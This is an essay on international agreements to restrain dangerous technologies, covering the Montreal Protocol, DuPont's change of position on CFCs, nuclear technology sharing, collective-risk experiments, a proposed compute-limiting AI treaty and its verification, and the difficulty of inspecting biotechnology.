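In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg compares successful and unsuccessful bans. Canada prohibited margarine for decades to protect dairy farmers, and in the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading, but people now use both freely. The bans on blinding laser weapons and on changing the weather for military purposes have largely held. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply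 in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. No ban Sandberg examined was completely effective.

### Four ways to change the incentives

When a technology is tempting, the parties that want restraint can pay a reluctant party, penalise it for staying outside the agreement, share the technology's benefits with it, or make everyone's compliance visible.

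Paying a party to agree works if its loss is small enough for the others to cover. A penalty places little burden on the members if everyone joins, because nobody then has to impose it, but the members must control something that outsiders need. Sharing the benefits reduces the loss from coming second, and therefore the winner's advantage. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, reducing that advantage makes a follower much more willing to pause.

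Being able to see whether others have stopped can remove a party's fear of being the only one to stop, but not its temptation to continue alone. This visibility can still support the other methods, for example by letting inspectors confirm who has earned a payment.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. Later amendments required industrialised countries to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995 and developing countries to stop by 2010.

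The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that did not join. According to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and said they would consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. A non-member could avoid these penalties by proving that it followed the Protocol's rules.

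South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, perhaps partly because members had threatened to restrict its trade. It made 36 percent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably soon have supplied itself. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and a ban on imports made with CFCs would have put those sales at risk because its factories used the chemicals. In 1993 the members decided against such a ban, because inspectors often could not detect that a manufacturer had used CFCs. South Korea had other reasons to join, including financial help, so the trade threat may not have been decisive. Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade limits were mainly meant to attract members or to stop the industry from moving abroad.

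Trade penalties and a ten-year grace period were not enough for most developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem. India and China, with almost 40 percent of the world's people, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. Its budget was $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million for India and China, then $510 million and $540 million for the next two three-year periods. That averages about $143 million a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of the $28 billion that Americans had been spending annually on goods and services involving CFCs.

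The fund could be small partly because the trade limits also gave countries a reason to join. Suppose there are ten equal countries, joining costs each $280 million, and an outsider loses $50 million in trade for every country that has joined. With four members, an outsider loses $200 million by staying out, so a payment of just over $80 million is enough to make joining worthwhile. The next country needs just over $30 million. With six members, staying out costs $300 million, so the remaining four join without payment. The members have spent about $110 million, whereas covering the full costs of all six newcomers would have taken $1.68 billion. In practice, countries may hold out for payment, and the real fund was open to most developing countries.

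By 1997, 163 countries had joined the Montreal Protocol. World production and use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had fallen by about 60 percent by 1993. But the grace period allowed consumption to keep growing in developing countries. Between 1986 and 1994, it rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India, while falling by 88 percent in the European Union. Smugglers also sold new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal. Members responded in 1997 by requiring licences for imports and exports.

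### Why DuPont changed its mind

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about half the American market and a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a danger to health, but it spent the next decade opposing regulation. It began to support a worldwide limit in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

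DuPont attributed its change of position on CFCs to science. In a 1986 statement, it said it had wanted regulators to wait because scientists expected ozone loss to be gradual and world CFC production was not growing. By 1986, production was rising again and British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. Early in 1988, DuPont was still telling American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Then a scientific panel reported that the northern hemisphere was losing ozone too, and within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. One of its managers later testified that nobody discussed the financial effects that week.

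*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that little was left to discuss because DuPont had already seen in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face fewer competitors. But customers would not buy them while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market.

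DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone. After the United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, European companies kept selling them, and American makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. DuPont supported a treaty partly because one would also limit its competitors.

DuPont's patents on CFC substitutes are a more plausible motive for wanting a ban than the expiry of its CFC patents, which some observers have suggested. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a way to make the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents around the time of the Protocol. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the expiry of the CFC patents had no influence. The dates support them, since those patents expired in the 1940s according to Smith (1998).

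Profit alone does not explain the timing, because DuPont identified that substitute in 1976 but opposed regulation for another ten years. It was not hiding a finished product either, since Smith found that its research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company average until after governments had signed the Protocol. DuPont probably came to support regulation because new science made regulation likely, it wanted the rules to cover its rivals, and the substitutes gave it a way to profit.

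CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so the company risked little if it misjudged how much it would profit from replacing them. It did partly misjudge this, since electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its substitutes, and Congress taxed some of its extra profits from CFCs. Leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, depend on their most capable models for most of their business. They also have no substitute product that would become more valuable if governments stopped them from building the next model.

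### Sharing nuclear technology in return for restraint

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more unequal than the Montreal Protocol. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, with no deadline, while the other members promised never to acquire any. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Other governments objected, and the final text added a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections.

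In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this kind of exchange and apply it to AI. Two states, a leader and a follower, decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may be a breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period.

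The leader can offer to share an older discovery with the follower each time it makes a new one, if the follower does no research of its own. The gap between them stays the same. The follower gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first. If either breaks the deal, both start racing.

The deal may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. At three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that keeps it to itself and 0.45 to each state if they share it. Withholding one therefore gains the leader 0.45 per period, more than the 0.25 it would lose to accidents in the follower's research, so it shares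 only if it also fears losing the race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear.

Sharing technology can persuade a follower to stay out of a race when paying it cash would fail. If the leader pays, its advantage grows until the follower can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader stops paying. The follower foresees this and starts racing before it falls that far behind. The leader expects this too, so the deal collapses at the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. But a payment deal can last if the gap grows slowly, and in some cases it works when technology sharing does not.

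Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if one side cannot check on the other. A follower able to do research in secret may decide that the cost and the risk of an accident outweigh its chance of winning. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share when a transfer is due, the follower will assume it has cheated.

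In this model, the leader keeps doing research until it reaches the breakthrough, so the deal stops only its rival. Such a deal would suit the United States if the main danger were a close race with China, but it would do little to reduce the risk that the leader loses control of its own AI.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason. Stafford and Trager cite research which found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join, especially after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device and most suppliers began to require nonproliferation commitments. But alliances also protected many states that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* also cites sanctions, export controls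 and the use of force, such as Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

Sharing nuclear technology can also help a state build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Several studies have found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but membership may not be the cause, because states that don't want a bomb are more willing to sign. The evidence best supports sharing that comes with inspections and that suppliers can cut off.

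### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

Historical agreements differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what made them work. Economists and biologists have therefore run simplified experiments in which groups must pay to avoid a disaster.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each of six students €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all of it. A fair share was €20 each, which was clearly worth paying when the risk of loss was 90 percent, because a student who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep only €4. The same student could expect to keep €36 if the risk was 10 percent.

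Those players all started equal. Tavoni and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, kept the €120 target, set the risk at 50 percent and made some groups unequal. In these groups, three of the players each lost €12 over the first three rounds, and the others lost nothing. Players in some groups could also announce how much they intended to give, but these announcements were not binding.

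In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about how many chips their group had to contribute to avoid a loss. Some groups of ten knew that they needed 150, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200.

| Experiment | Participants | Version | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 180 | 90 percent risk | 5 of 10 |
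| | | 50 percent risk | 1 of 10 |
| | | 10 percent risk | 0 of 10 |
| Tavoni and colleagues | 240 | Equal players | 5 of 10 |
| | | Unequal players | 2 of 10 |
| | | Equal players who could announce plans | 7 of 10 |
| | | Unequal players who could announce plans | 6 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 400 | Known threshold | About 8 in 10 |
| | | Unknown threshold | Almost none |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, and communication seems to have offset most of that effect. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the richer players tended to give more early on. But the samples were so small that even if inequality made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 5 successful groups against 2 about a third of the time.

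An unknown threshold has a much clearer effect, which simple arithmetic explains. Suppose ten players each lose €15 if the group falls short. When the threshold is known, the player who gives the last chip needed avoids a €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, an extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Giving a €1 chip is then worthwhile for the group, which gains €1.50, but not for the player who gives it. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. When Barrett and Dannenberg made only the size of the loss uncertain, players continued to cooperate.

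AI looks more like the version of the experiment in which cooperation failed, since nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Governments can agree on a precise limit, which makes cheating easier to define, but this would not restore the players' incentive to cooperate, which came from knowing exactly where the danger began.

The experiments are a poor guide to states and companies in other ways. The participants were students playing for tens of euros, and they could see what everyone had contributed. No player could gain power over the others by refusing to pay, so the experiments leave out the winner's advantage. But governments can offer payments, impose penalties and negotiate for years, which the students could not. The results are therefore more useful for understanding fear and coordination than for predicting what a state will do when it thinks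 it can win.

### What an AI agreement could exchange

China wants advanced chips, and the United States wants to know how Chinese companies use them. The United States could sell more chips to data centres that accept inspections. But chips that serve customers can later be used to train a more dangerous model, just as civilian nuclear aid can be diverted to weapons. The Montreal Protocol's fund had an easier task, since a refrigerator factory that switched to substitutes no longer needed CFCs.

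The leader could instead let followers use its models over the internet without giving them the models themselves, and withdraw access from any country that broke the agreement. But followers would learn little about how to build such models. Stafford and Trager's analysis of cash payments suggests that as a follower's ability to resume the race faded, the leader would have less reason to keep its promise. Sharing methods for making AI safe would be less risky, and both sides would benefit if the other had fewer accidents.

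Penalties would work best on smaller countries. Since so few companies make advanced AI chips, a coalition that included their home governments could deny chips to outsiders, much as members of the Montreal Protocol denied CFCs to non-members. The United States and China are harder to penalise. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it could use chips as a reward only by offering to relax those limits.

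### What large chip clusters reveal

The most detailed public proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement's main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

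| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Restricted |
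| Using existing AI models | Allowed |

Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might do some of the checking. Other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and face sanctions if they refused.

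The 16-chip limit fits the training limits fairly well. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitored level and almost five years to reach the banned one. A government that linked 100 hidden groups of 16 could in principle reach the banned level in 18 days, though slow connections between the sites would add to that time. The chips would cost about $50 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 per group. The limit is therefore a much greater obstacle to a small company than to a state, and its success depends on governments finding nearly all the chips.

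A large data centre is easy to notice because of its size, power supply and cooling equipment. It also takes many months to build, which should give rivals early warning. Early warning matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can collapse if companies take too long to notice a breach. But satellites cannot show what the chips inside are calculating. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Even inspectors on site may struggle to tell training from serving customers, because a model produces huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning too.

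Counting chips also doesn't detect better training methods. If new methods made training three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, about twice what DeepSeek used to train R1. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, but a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre. Capable AI makes this harder still, since it can do some of the research. The draft is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had reached its research threshold suggests there may be little time left.

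Limits on AI training are also more complicated than most successful weapons bans. In an excerpt reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that countries keep to simple, complete bans more reliably than to detailed limits on use. European armies largely avoided using poison gas against each other in the Second World War but failed to keep to limits on bombing. "No gas" was a clear rule, whereas people could argue about which targets were civilian. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is exact, but nothing obviously dangerous happens when a company crosses it, so governments could always argue for a slightly higher one.

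Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, delay useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it. The United States would have reason to refuse because it would lose more of its advantage, and China because it would have to let foreigners inspect data centres that may also serve its security agencies.

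### Why biotechnology is harder to inspect

A laboratory that could make a dangerous germ may need only a few rooms. Hospitals, universities and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment, such as incubators, fermenters and machines that copy DNA. Any biological equivalent of the 16-chip limit that caught the dangerous work would also cover thousands of harmless laboratories. This was part of the difficulty with the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons.

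Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, because no country can build a bomb without one of them. Biological inspectors have no such material to track. The closest equivalent is synthetic DNA, which many scientists order from specialist companies. These companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a buyer could look for a company that doesn't, or make the DNA on a machine in their own laboratory.

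The nuclear bargain would also be riskier in biology. Poorer countries want equipment and training to fight disease, and much of this would help a weapons programme too. Suppliers can stop delivering reactor fuel if a country breaks its promises, but they cannot take back skills its scientists have learned. Offering vaccines and medicines instead is safer, although it gives the receiving country less independence.

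Fewer people want the most dangerous products of biotechnology, such as mirror bacteria, than want those of AI, so restraint in biotechnology can survive with weaker inspections. That would change if someone found a profitable use for such an organism. AI projects are currently easier for inspectors to find because they need many chips. If a dangerous model came to need only a few dozen, AI projects would be as hard to find as biological ones, and many more people would be pursuing them.
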